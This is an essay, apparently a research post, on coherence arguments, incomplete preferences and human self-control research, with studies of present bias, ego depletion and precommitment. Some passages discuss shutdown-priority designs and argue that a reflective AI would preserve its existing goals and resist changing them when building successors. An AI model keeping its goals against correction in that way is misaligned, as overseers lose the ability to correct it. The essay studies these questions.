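Writers on AI safety often appeal to "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk pursuing a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if some alternative is better in a respect the agent cares about and worse in none. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) reviewed the results usually cited and found that none proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The Complete Class Theorem is about dominated policies, but it assumes completeness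 and transitivity. Money pump arguments also rest on assumptions that an opponent can deny.

Thornley concentrates on completeness, which rules out preferential gaps but allows indifference. Someone who doesn't care which of two $10 pots she gets is indifferent, because she will care as soon as one of them contains $11. Someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album has a preferential gap, because she may still be unable to choose if a dollar comes with the egg. Completeness looks harmless because an agent who faces two options has to do something, whether or not she has a gap.

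Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, gives the example of Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. A slightly better chance of helping the war effort would not have settled the choice for him. According to Wang, most philosophers who work on such cases think the difficulty comes from the values themselves and would remain even with perfect information, though a minority attribute it to ignorance.

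In a money pump for completeness, the owner of the egg would trade it for the album, which her preferences permit. She would then trade the album for the same egg with a scratch on it, which they also permit, because the scratch isn't enough to make her prefer the album. She would end up with something strictly worse than what she started with.

Nothing forced her to, though. Thornley points out that she can follow a simple rule of never choosing an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. After giving up the intact egg, she refuses the scratched one and keeps the album. The rule never makes her act against a preference, provided her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee both the offers and her own later choices.

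In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen proved that agents who follow a refined version of this rule are never forced into a sure loss and never drift into one. Some of his theorems cover choice under uncertainty. Wentworth and Lorell had argued in *Why not subagents* that avoiding dominated strategies does imply maximising utility. Thornley replied that they had considered only a short-sighted rule, under which an agent with several utility functions refuses any trade that one of those functions ranks below what it already has. That rule does lead to dominated strategies, but an agent with gaps in its preferences doesn't have to use it.

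An agent that remembers what it has turned down might gradually fill in the gaps in its preferences, until it behaves as if they were complete. Petersen answers this worry with the example of a mule that can't compare hay and water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't show that it preferred the hay all along. The worry is harder to answer when an agent comes across options it had never conceived of. Some gaps may then close in practice, but Petersen proved that there is a permanent limit on how many can.

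I think this is enough to show that exploitation alone doesn't force completeness on anyone.

However, Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proves that when preferences over a rich enough range of options are incomplete, the independence axiom conflicts with another plausible principle, negative dominance. This principle says that anyone who prefers one lottery to another must prefer at least one possible outcome of the first to at least one possible outcome of the second. Anyone who defends incomplete preferences therefore has to give up one principle or the other.

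Most AI systems must treat any two options as better, worse or equal because, as Wang observes, designers usually combine a system's objectives into a single score. The main alternative is to list every option that no other option beats on one objective without doing worse on another. But such a list doesn't separate hard choices from easy ones. Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake could both appear on it, even though the choice between them is easy.

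Developers commonly train language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer, without letting them decline to choose. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that someone who has to choose between options she can't compare will appear irrational, because she may choose differently the next time. Some apparent human inconsistency therefore comes from forcing a choice. A person who can't compare Lisbon and Barcelona may pick one this year and the other next year without acting against her values. A smoker does act against her values if she definitely thought she shouldn't smoke the cigarette and smoked it anyway.

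### Would a capable mind stop paying?

Even where inconsistency is harmful, capable minds won't necessarily be free of it, but there are reasons to expect that they will be. Levine suggests that competition may select against agents who pay for a series of trades that leaves them where they started. Bales adds that developers will put enormous effort into making AI systems competent, and that AI will help them.

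But Bales doubts that this pressure will make agents fully consistent. Company boards face fierce competition, and many decide by majority vote. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board has cyclic preferences even though each director may be consistent. Boards keep voting this way, presumably because hardly anyone exploits the cycles or because voting has advantages that outweigh them. There is also some evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do, possibly because more intelligent creatures make finer distinctions and so have more preferences to keep consistent. Bales treats these points as only suggestive, and a board isn't a single mind. Still, the argument needs comparisons between more and less intelligent agents, and the animal evidence provides one.

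The benefits of consistency are also smaller than they look. To run a money pump, someone has to know the victim's preferences, want to exploit them and control the relevant goods. Someone who meets these conditions can often lie to or threaten the victim instead, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect against either. Tobacco companies do know what the smoker wants and control the supply, but she can pay them for decades and still be good at her job.

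Consistency also has drawbacks. Effort that goes into making a system's preferences consistent can't go into improving, say, its understanding of finance. And maximising expected utility exactly takes an impractical amount of computation unless the agent represents the world very coarsely, which Levine also counts as a serious problem with the theory. Bales settles on the weaker claim that the pressure will make AI systems somewhat more consistent, mostly in situations they are likely to meet. That seems about right, and it would be true of people too.

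Continuity is a special case because nobody has found a money pump that exploits agents who violate it. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid a 1% risk of some disaster, the same penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk, and so on for ever smaller risks. This may be foolish, but it isn't a guaranteed loss. Benavoli and colleagues want AI systems to be designed to violate continuity, by giving shutdown instructions absolute priority over the system's current task. Thornley has proposed using preferential gaps for a similar purpose. If designers adopted either idea, a highly capable system might violate the axioms by design.

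### Everything maximises something

Suppose these difficulties went away and capable minds did maximise expected utility. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has pointed out that this would tell us very little, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. A function that assigns 1 to whatever an agent does in each situation and 0 to every other action gives the agent a perfect score. A robot that only twitches maximises such a function, and so does the smoker, who earns one point for resolving to quit in the morning and another for lighting up that evening. The academic's trades also maximise a utility function if holding contract A after three trades counts as a different outcome from holding it at the start.

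The theorem has content only if we restrict what counts as an outcome, for example to how things stand at the end and not how they got there. The axioms don't supply that restriction. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies to Shah that the arguments still show a pressure towards consistently promoting favoured outcomes. One could defend a similar claim on the grounds that developers reward AI systems for results during training, and a system that keeps returning to where it started achieves fewer of them. But that is a prediction about engineering, not a theorem, and Levine warns that a system trained on a reward often doesn't adopt that reward as its goal. Researchers therefore have to measure how consistent actual models become.

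Shah's construction has the same defect as Caplan's use of revealed preference. In both, the standard is inferred from the behaviour it is used to judge, so the behaviour can't fall short of it.

### Consistent about what?

Consistency doesn't favour any particular goal. If an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms, the reverse preferences do too, with −u as the utility function. Somebody who wanted as much lung damage as possible could be just as coherent as somebody who wanted none.

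Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a parallel claim about intelligence, that more or less any level of it could be combined with more or less any final goal. He says "more or less" because a few combinations fail. For example, a system whose final goal was to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. If goals and intelligence do vary independently, intelligence alone can't align a system with anything in particular, so alignment has to come from something else, such as training or upbringing.

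Strictly, though, the thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. The processes that produce intelligent beings may still favour some goals over others, as evolution seems to have favoured caring for one's children. The thesis also doesn't support the idea that "aligned" is meaningless when applied to intelligent beings, because it assumes they have final goals that could be compared with a standard.

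### What a reflective mind would keep

Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect superhuman AI to be disastrous, argue in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* that a capable AI would probably notice its inner conflicts and settle them, but would have to use the preferences it already had. They therefore reject the view that a really intelligent being would think about its goals and improve them. People also rely on their existing preferences when they reflect on how they would like to be. They don't resolve to spend their lives at sperm and egg donor clinics, even though that would spread their genes.

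They also argue that reflection corrects beliefs more reliably than goals. Almost any goal is easier to reach with accurate predictions, so an AI that kept mispredicting the results of experiments would have a reason to fix the fault. An AI that wanted to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall would find, on reflection, that wanting this led to more such cheesecakes, so by its own standard it would have no reason to change the goal.

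Present bias gives a fairly encouraging answer to the question of which values would win. Suppose the smoker would otherwise smoke every evening, and tonight somebody offers her a pill that permanently removes her present bias. If she takes it now, she gives up tonight's cigarette, which is worth 1 to her (6 minus 5). But she now values each later cigarette at minus 2 (3 minus 5), so with even one more evening ahead of her, she would rather take the pill now than never, even by her biased preferences. She would most like to smoke tonight and take the pill tomorrow, but if nothing binds her to that plan, she will think the same thing tomorrow night.

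Cyclic preferences are less helpful. The academic can become consistent by reversing any one of her three preferences. Reversing C over A puts A on top, reversing A over B puts B on top, and reversing B over C puts C on top. Each change goes against one of her current preferences. Bales makes this point about an AI designing its successor. If the AI prefers C to A, it has a reason not to build something that will pay to get A instead of C.

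Yudkowsky and Soares expect much to depend on such accidents. For example, an AI might have an impulse of curiosity but no fondness for it, and so replace it with explicit calculations of what is worth finding out. They concede that human reflection is messier than their simple picture of an agent revising itself by fixed standards. Someone who first drove a route only to buy groceries may come to love the drive, and some people who saw nothing wrong with slavery have come to care about the people enslaved. Yudkowsky and Soares take this messiness as a sign that AI will be strange in its own ways. It could equally mean that an AI trained on human writing would pick up some of people's readiness to let arguments change what they care about, though that would not make the outcome easier to predict.

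Through reflection, the smoker could get rid of either her craving or her wish to quit. Her conduct would match her values in both cases, so measuring her self-alignment afterwards would not show which had happened.

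## How people fail and succeed at self-control

We have to learn how often people act against their own values from observation rather than from theorems. This requires finding out both what a person did and what she thought best at the time. Her judgement is hard to observe, so most studies use a stand-in, such as a choice she made in advance, a goal she says she has, or her later opinion of what she did.

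### Choosing ahead and choosing on the spot

In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered 200 employees at banks, shops, a hospital and other workplaces in Amsterdam a free snack that would arrive a week later. The employees chose in advance between fruit and junk food (chocolate bars, crisps or nuts). When the researchers came back, they asked each person what they wanted right now, without mentioning the earlier choice. Many people felt they ought to take the snack they had originally picked, and the researchers told them they could have whatever they liked.

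They timed each visit either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, when most people are hungry. That gave four groups of 50:

| Hungry when choosing ahead? | Hungry at snack time? | Chose fruit in advance | Of those, switched to junk food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 22% | 82% |
| No | Yes | 44% | 82% |
| Yes | No | 56% | 69% |
| No | No | 74% | 62% |

Overall, 99 people chose fruit in advance, but about 70 of them switched to junk food on the day. Only about five of the other 101 switched to fruit. The share choosing fruit therefore fell from about half to about 17%.

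Most people in the last row who had chosen fruit still switched, even though they had just eaten on both occasions and could tell what they would want from what they wanted already. So forgetting how hungry they would be can't explain the switch. Read and van Leeuwen compare these people to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. Such smokers know how strong the desire is because they are feeling it, but they demand restraint only from their future selves.

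The experiment is good evidence that people's choices move towards the tempting option as it gets close. It is weaker evidence of akrasia, because nobody asked the participants what they thought best when they chose the chocolate. The advance choices are also an imperfect measure of people's values, because they depended partly on whether people had just had lunch. Among those who would be hungry at snack time, 44% chose fruit if they had just had lunch and 22% if they hadn't.

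Economists measure the size of this shift with the present-bias parameter β, the weight a person gives to anything that isn't immediate. Someone with a β of 1 has no present bias, and the smoker who halved the weight of tomorrow's harm had a β of 0.5. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) combined 86 studies and estimated β at 0.94 for money and 0.75 for other rewards.

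At 0.75, the smoker would not have lit her cigarette. The 10 units of harm would have counted as 7.5 when she made the choice, which is still more than the 6 units of pleasure. Present bias of that size reverses her plan only if the harm is between 6 and 8 units. So an average amount of present bias can reverse fairly close decisions, but something else has to explain why people do things they think are far worse than the alternative. Addiction is an obvious candidate in her case.

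The low figure for money may not mean that people are more rational about it. Someone who receives $20 today doesn't have to spend it today, so choosing between payment dates isn't the same as choosing when to enjoy something. *Working over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2015) avoided this problem by having people schedule tedious tasks, which are unpleasant while people do them. It found very little inconsistency in choices about money but clear present bias in choices about work. Participants who were more present-biased about work were also more likely to want to be bound to their earlier schedule, which suggests that some of them knew they were present-biased.

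But published estimates vary a lot. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (2021) covers 220 estimates from 28 articles that used one method. People were present-biased on average, but researchers seem to have reported larger biases somewhat more readily than smaller ones, and correcting for this shrank the gap between money and other rewards. Cheung and colleagues found no such selective reporting for non-monetary rewards. The bias is probably real, but 0.75 is an average over very different rewards and shouldn't be read as a constant of human nature.

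### Does willpower run out?

In 1998 Roy Baumeister and colleagues published an experiment in which hungry students sat in a room that smelled of fresh chocolate cookies. Some could eat the cookies, and others only radishes. The radish group then gave up sooner on a puzzle that, unknown to them, had no solution. Baumeister proposed that self-control uses up a limited resource, and the resulting state became known as ego depletion. This theory would explain the smoker's evening, because after resisting cigarettes all day she would have no willpower left by nine.

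Other psychologists ran many experiments of the same type, in which a first task demands self-control and a second measures how much is left. According to the magazine Discover, a 2010 meta-analysis found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations (d = 0.62). With an effect of that size, the average depleted person does worse than about 73% of people who aren't depleted.

Later meta-analyses raised concerns about bias in this literature, which led to *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect*. It tested 2,141 people in 23 laboratories and concluded that the results were consistent with no effect. Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs, another pioneer of the theory, called the project a "misguided effort".

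Vohs, one of the theory's main proponents, then led a larger test, so it was unlikely to be biased against the theory. In *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021) had 36 laboratories each use one of two procedures, with 3,531 participants in all. They found an effect of 0.06, and the data were four times as likely if there was no effect than if there was one of about the size they had expected. When they included the people they had first excluded, the effect was 0.08, and it seemed to be larger in people who reported more fatigue.

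The theory still has defenders. *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024) maintains that its replicability "has now been well established", mainly because studies have used longer and more tiring first tasks. For example, in *Revisiting Ego Depletion* (2025), Dang, Xiao and colleagues had people spend 30 to 40 minutes looking away from things that suddenly appeared on a screen, then had them do a second task in which they pressed a key for some signals and held back for others. They found effect sizes of 0.31 to 0.35 across 14 samples with 2,078 people.

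Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist who used to believe in ego depletion, titled his commentary *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*. That seems right, since it would be strange if half an hour of a demanding task had no effect on people. The finding doesn't support the claim that made the theory famous, that a few minutes of resisting a cookie would use up willpower. A long and exhausting day may well make the smoker more likely to give in, but turning down one cigarette at lunch probably won't. Sripada's suggestion that the difficulty comes from having to suppress hundreds of impulses remains possible, since none of these experiments lasted long enough to test it.

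### Two systems or one weighing?

Many psychologists explain lapses in self-control as a contest between two systems. *The 'Operational' Definition of Self-Control* (Gillebaart, 2018) describes this account, in which a "hot" system is fast, associative and always on, while a "cold" system is slower and works only when a person has energy and attention to spare. Self-control means that the cold system overrides the hot one, and a lapse, such as a smoker lighting up, happens when it fails to.

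Dill and Holton (2014), in *The Addict in Us all*, defend a version of this view based on research into dopamine. In rats, dopamine is associated with wanting something rather than enjoying it, although it was long thought to signal pleasure. Rats with artificially high dopamine will work much harder for something that gives them no pleasure, and rats with too little won't work for something they would really enjoy. Addictive drugs raise dopamine directly, so they can produce a strong and lasting desire out of proportion to the pleasure they give. Dill and Holton think that ordinary appetites work through the same mechanism, and that this is why people can still crave crisps when they believe that eating more would be unpleasant. Other desires disappear along with the reasons for them. Most people stop wanting a new phone, for example, if every reviewer says it is terrible.

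This explains well how a smoker can want a cigarette she thinks worthless. But Dill and Holton also argue that people have a separate capacity for self-control, which can help them resist a stronger desire. Their two main pieces of evidence were ego depletion and studies of patients with damage to part of the frontal lobes. They wrote before the large replication attempts on ego depletion, and that part of their case is now much weaker.

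On the rival account there is only one process, which adds up everything that matters about an option, with a weight for each thing. For food, it might look like this:

value = (weight on taste × taste) + (weight on health × health)

Suppose a chocolate bar scores 2 for taste and −2 for health. A person who gives taste a weight of 1 and health a weight of 0.5 values the bar at 2 − 1 = 1 and eats it. If her weight on health rises to 1.5, the value falls to 2 − 3 = −1, and she turns the bar down.

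On this account, "self-control" is just a name for choices in which the long-term consideration has enough weight. Much of its support comes from a 2009 brain-imaging study of dieters by Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel. The dieters rated foods for taste and for health, then decided in a scanner which to eat. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, tracked how much they wanted each food. It tracked both the taste and health ratings in dieters who mostly resisted, but only taste in those who mostly gave in. A second region, the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, was more active when people resisted, and Hare and colleagues concluded that it brought health into the calculation.

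*Can we have a second helping?* (Scholz, Chan and colleagues, 2022) repeated the study with 80 people and a plan registered in advance. It again found the value signal and the difference between the two groups, but it did not find strong support for the role of the second region. This is only a partial failure to replicate, because just 15 of the 80 counted as successful self-controllers, and a comparison with so small a group can easily miss a real difference. *Restricting Temptations* (Crockett, Braams and colleagues, 2013) found more activity in that region when people were resisting a temptation, though it scanned only about 20 men.

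All 80 participants said they were dieting, but four in five did not meet a low standard for successful self-control. They had to refuse tasty junk food, or accept healthy food they disliked, in at least half of the choices that called for it. However, Scholz and colleagues had deliberately recruited people who enjoy junk food.

The imaging evidence favours a single weighing, at least for the final choice. It also fits surprisingly well with Aristotle's distinction between having knowledge and using it. The dieters who gave in knew which foods were unhealthy, having just rated them, but the brain signal that correlated with their choices did not reflect that knowledge. Dill and Holton's account of craving could still explain where some of the weights come from.

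Akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement, is possible even if the brain makes each choice through a single weighing of options. People would then always choose what they valued most, but only in the sense that "value" means whatever predicts the choice. A smoker's judgement that she shouldn't smoke is different from value in that sense, and no brain-imaging study has shown that the two always agree.

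### When the standard moves

So far the standard people try to meet has been something fixed, such as a diet. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tested whether people's moral judgements are stable enough to serve as one. They asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including how many children depended on them, how long they had waited, how much they used to drink and how many violent crimes they had committed. Each session had 60 such pairs. Six pairs came up twice in every session, in shuffled order so that people wouldn't recognise them.

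Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, between 6% and 20% of answers to a repeated pair differed from the person's usual answer, depending on the pair. Somebody who saw a pair six times and tossed a coin each time would differ from their own majority answer about 34% of the time. So people were quite consistent on the easy pairs, where nearly everything favoured one patient, but on the hardest pairs, where four considerations favoured each patient, they departed from their usual answer more than half as often as a coin-tosser would. The true rates may be higher, because two-thirds of those who passed the attention checks dropped out before the third session, and those who stayed were probably more conscientious.

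Some of this is noise from tiredness or wandering attention. But Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session, and found that two models of the same person agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Inattention alone wouldn't cause this, because it should make any two sessions differ equally. Some people seem to have changed how they decided, for instance by considering fewer factors in later sessions. Haste doesn't look like the main cause either, because slower answers were associated with less stability.

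None of these people acted against their values. Someone who favours one patient on Monday and the other on Thursday may be unable to compare them, like the traveller who can't compare Lisbon and Barcelona. We would expect this if people's values settle easy cases but not hard ones. It supports the mixed view that only some questions about whether a person is aligned with herself have answers.

### A week of desires

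Researchers use diaries to study how often people are in conflict with themselves in ordinary life, which laboratory tasks can't show. Participants report what they are feeling and doing when a phone or pager signals them several times a day. In the best-known study of this kind, published by Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues in 2012, 205 adults reported 7,827 desires over a week. Most of the desires were harmless. People acted on about 70% of the desires they didn't try to resist and about 17% of those they tried to resist.

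Dück, Overmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting the interplay of model-based control, impulsivity and compulsivity on self-control*, used the same method with 236 people, who received eight prompts a day. Participants reported a desire at 72% of the prompts. They said 40% of their desires conflicted with a personal goal, and they acted on 56% of those. The average person reported about 35 desires in the week, of which 14 conflicted with a goal, and acted on 8 of those 14.

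The 56% and Hofmann's 17% are compatible because Hofmann's figure covers only desires that people tried to resist, while the newer one includes conflicting desires that they gave in to without a struggle.

Eight lapses in a week is a lot, but some may not be akratic, since a desire can conflict with one goal and still be the best thing to act on, as when the smoker accepts a cigarette from a friend she hasn't seen for years. The count could also be too low, since people may not notice a conflict, or may talk themselves out of it before the phone buzzes. Taken at face value, the count means people give in to about a fifth of their desires despite a conflict with their goals. The rest either don't conflict with their goals or are resisted, so self-alignment in daily life is partial but substantial.

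The number of conflicting desires also varied between people, with a standard deviation of 8.5 around an average of 14, so some people faced several times as many as others. In *The association between the error-related negativity and self-control* (Overmeyer, Kräplin and colleagues, 2026), a diary study of 221 people, those with more compulsive tendencies gave in more often. Dück and colleagues found no such direct link, though their more compulsive participants did report more desires and more conflicts. Both teams worked in Dresden, and Overmeyer's participants were mostly well-educated people in their twenties, so these rates may not hold for other groups.

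Dück and colleagues focused mainly on model-based control, the ability to plan by working out where each action is likely to lead. This bears on whether intelligence makes self-alignment more likely, because planning is a large part of what people mean by intelligence. They measured model-based control with a game in which the player's first choice usually leads to one screen but occasionally to another, and the player may win something on the screen they reach. If a player wins on the less likely screen, someone who just repeats winning choices will make the same first choice again. A planner will switch, because the other choice is more likely to lead back to the winning screen.

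Dück and colleagues found that better planners were no better at resisting their desires, whether planning was measured from people's choices or from their brain activity. Resistance depended on how strong the desire was and how sharply it conflicted with a goal. One brain measure was associated with fewer lapses in people with some combinations of personality traits and more in people with others, but that pattern disappeared when the researchers looked only at desires that conflicted with a goal, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The study used one game, which is a narrow measure of planning, and all the participants were human, so the result is weak evidence about minds far more capable than ours. Still, it doesn't support the idea that being better at working out consequences makes people more faithful to their goals.

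### Why some people are tempted less

Gillebaart reports that, in the diaries, people who scored higher on self-control felt fewer temptations, had fewer conflicts and resisted less. This suggests that self-control does not consist mainly of suppressing urges. If it did, people with more self-control should spend more time suppressing them.

One reason seems to be that they avoid temptation. Given the option, they more often choose to work somewhere without distractions. They also have stronger habits of studying, exercising and eating well, and weaker habits of eating unhealthy snacks, so less of their good behavior requires a decision. A smoker of this kind would keep no cigarettes in the house, and so wouldn't have to refuse one at nine in the evening.

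Another possibility is that people with more self-control mind chores less. In *Don't Mind If I Do*, Gillebaart and Kroese (2020) asked 250 people how unpleasant they found chores like recycling and saving energy. People with more self-control found them slightly less unpleasant (a correlation of −0.21), and people who found them less unpleasant did them much more often (−0.57). The same pattern appeared for healthy eating and exercise. These were one-off surveys, so it is equally possible that doing a chore regularly makes people mind it less.

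Another possible explanation is that the usual questionnaire partly measures how weak people's cravings are. People report whether they agree with statements such as "I am good at resisting temptation", and somebody who is hardly ever tempted may well say yes. This makes no difference to self-alignment, because a person who thinks she shouldn't smoke and doesn't want to is at least as self-aligned as one who wants to and holds out. But it does mean that how hard people try to resist temptation is a poor guide to how well they live up to their values.

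*Digital disconnection as a self-regulatory strategy against procrastination* (Klingelhoefer, Gilbert and Meier, 2026) surveyed 237 young adults up to five times a day for two weeks. Each short survey asked whether they had deliberately limited their use of digital media, for example by putting the phone away or muting a chat. They had done so in 59% of the two-hour periods covered. Those with more self-control did it more often, and participants generally did it more when their phones were getting in the way of something important.

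The surveys also asked how far people had "needlessly delayed" a task, on a scale from 1 to 7. This is a better stand-in for judgement than most because each person decides which delays were needless. People procrastinated about 0.3 points less in periods when they had disconnected than in their other periods, with a smaller benefit in the following period. But people who disconnected often didn't procrastinate less overall than people who rarely disconnected. Perhaps those who need the strategy most also use it most. Or perhaps people put their phones away when they already feel like working, in which case disconnecting explains less of the difference. Separating these explanations requires an experiment rather than a diary study.

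### Paying for fewer options

Crockett and colleagues tested precommitment, which means removing a temptation before it arrives. Men chose between seeing a mildly appealing erotic picture at once and waiting for one they liked much better. Every round lasted equally long, so choosing the immediate picture didn't let them finish sooner. In one version, the inferior picture stayed available throughout the wait, and they had to keep resisting it. In another, they could give up the option of seeing it, and they got the better picture more often.

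Crockett and colleagues add that the most impulsive men benefited most, but this is partly because of how they calculated it. They defined impulsivity as giving in when the inferior picture stayed available, and measured the benefit against an average that included those same rounds. A man who happened to do badly in those rounds would therefore seem both more impulsive and to have improved more.

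Field trials test the idea with higher stakes. Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin worked with a bank in the Philippines that offered randomly chosen customers a savings account they couldn't withdraw from until they reached a date or an amount they had set themselves. The account paid no extra interest, but 28% of the customers offered it opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among customers who got the offer, including those who turned it down, than in the control group. Women whose survey answers showed present bias were especially likely to sign up.

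Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines a harsher contract. The smokers paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. If they failed, the money went to charity. Only 11% signed up, but smokers who got the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who didn't. If the offer made no difference to the people who declined it, the contract raised the chance of passing by about 27 points among those who signed. That is impressive for a stop-smoking programme, but it also means the contract didn't change the result for nearly three-quarters of the people who signed. They either would have quit anyway or failed the test and lost their deposits.

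These contracts would be useless to someone whose preferences never reversed, since all they can do is take away her options or her money. A smoker who signs one evidently expects to want cigarettes later and does not want that desire to lead her to smoke. This is close to what Frankfurt called a second-order volition, and she has staked money on it, which is hard to reconcile with Caplan's view that she simply prefers to smoke.

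However, payment alone can't show which wish she endorses, because the present-biased smoker would pay a friend to take her cigarettes away and then pay again the next evening to get them back. The two wishes lead people to make different kinds of plans, which are better evidence. Smokers do plan for their cravings, for instance by buying a carton before a long trip, but that only keeps the option of smoking open. Hardly anyone would sign a contract that fined them for not smoking. People do sometimes restrict themselves for other reasons, though, and a saver may lock up her money mainly to keep it from her relatives.

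The motives of the 89% of smokers who declined the contracts are less clear. Some may have been content to smoke, some may have thought they could quit without help, and some may have wanted to quit but expected to fail and lose their money. The trial therefore shows that some smokers are willing to pay to stop, but not what share of smokers are acting against their own judgement.

Someone who abstains only to save her deposit has still become more faithful to her values, because self-alignment depends on whether her conduct matches what she thinks best, and she set up the penalty herself because of what she thought best. Giné, Karlan and Zinman also gave the smokers a surprise test a year after the start, when the deposits were no longer at stake. The difference between the groups was still there, so some of those who signed had evidently stopped needing the contract.

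## How people come to have values

The smokers who signed deposit contracts wanted cigarettes and also wanted to be free of them. Nobody is born with either desire, so they must have acquired both. If people acquire values through a general kind of learning, a machine that learned in a similar way might acquire values too, and those values might conflict just as much.

### Learning from surprises

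On the standard account, people and animals learn when things turn out better or worse than they expected. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes an effect called blocking. If a rat has fully learned that a light means food, and an experimenter then adds a tone to the light, the rat learns nothing about the tone because it already expected the food.

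The size of the surprise is the reward prediction error, δ. If r is the reward someone gets and V is the reward she expected, then

δ = r − V, and the new V is V + αδ,

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast she learns. Suppose the smoker expected nothing from her first cigarette, got 8 units of reward from it, and has an α of 0.5. The error is 8, so her expectation rises to 4. The second cigarette gives an error of 4 and raises her expectation to 6. The third gives an error of 2 and raises it to 7.

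In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended this rule to cover sequences of events. In their version the error also includes what the learner expects next, so δ = r + γV′ − V, where V′ is the value of the next situation and γ discounts it for delay. Suppose the smoker steps onto her balcony to have that third cigarette. The balcony has no value for her yet, but lighting up has a value of 6. If we ignore the discount, the error is 6 and the balcony's value rises to 3, although nothing pleasant has happened there. After a few months the balcony, the lighter and the end of dinner will have high values.

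This is enough to produce a conflict. Deciding to quit neither brings nor withholds a reward, so by this rule it doesn't change the stored values, and the balcony is as attractive that evening as it was the day before. Its value falls only when she stands there without smoking and the expected reward doesn't come. Lung disease has little influence because it comes decades later, and the discount shrinks its weight to almost nothing.

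The rule became famous in neuroscience in 1997, when Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported recordings of macaque neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. Between 55% and 80% of these neurons fired more at an unexpected reward, didn't react to a fully expected one, and fired less when an expected reward failed to appear. According to the review *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* (2010), the response also grows with the size of the error. In a later experiment on rats, Steinberg and colleagues activated dopamine neurons artificially during blocking, and the rats learned about the added cue after all. So the signal seems to cause learning, not just accompany it.

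Some researchers explain addiction as an error that never shrinks because drugs raise dopamine directly. If nicotine kept the smoker's error from falling below 2, each cigarette after the third would add another 1 to its value, which would soon pass 8 and keep climbing. Dudhabhate and Costa note extensive debate about whether this explanation is correct.

The arithmetic is also too simple. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) found that mice learn more from each reward when rewards are further apart, so the total they learn in a fixed time doesn't depend on the number of rewards. If that held for smokers, someone who smoked five cigarettes a day would come to associate her balcony with nicotine about as fast as someone who smoked twenty.

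### Habits and plans

Stored values let a person choose without thinking about consequences. Psychologists contrast this habitual choice with model-based choice, the kind of planning that Dück and colleagues measured. Edward Tolman and others showed long ago that animals can do something like this planning. They learn associations while exploring freely, without reward, and use them later.

New information affects the two kinds of choice differently. If a doctor shows the smoker a worrying scan, her plans can change that afternoon, but her stored values will change only through experience. She can therefore sincerely plan to quit and still want to go out to the balcony and smoke.

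Repetition may also strengthen the pull of an action. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025) reports that mice have a second dopamine signal, in another part of the brain, that strengthens whatever action the animal keeps taking in response to a sound, regardless of what it is worth. On its own, this signal can't teach a mouse to seek rewards, but it helps entrench what the mouse has learned. A similar signal in people would make smoking after dinner more automatic just because the smoker has done it so often.

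Habit alone doesn't explain akrasia, which is acting against one's own judgement. A smoker who lights a cigarette while thinking about something else is being absent-minded, like Aristotle's drunk reciting verses. To act against her judgement, she has to smoke intentionally, which suggests that she also wants to smoke.

### Wanting without liking

Dill and Holton's argument that people can crave things they don't enjoy relied on research by Kent Berridge, who at first shared the old view that dopamine produces pleasure. He measured pleasure in rats by their faces, since rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as babies do. He expected drugs that block dopamine to reduce the lip-licking, but they made no difference, as Robinson and Berridge (2024) recall in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in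 the relevant areas never ate or drank voluntarily, yet they reacted normally when an experimenter put something sweet in their mouths. People with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, also give milkshakes normal ratings for pleasantness, even when they have become apathetic about rewards.

Robinson and Berridge concluded that dopamine produces wanting but not liking. They combined this with the finding that repeated drug use can make the dopamine system more reactive for months or years after the last dose. A drug user can therefore come to want a drug more and more without liking it any better. This happens only to vulnerable people, which may be why no more than 25–40% of those who try heroin become addicted.

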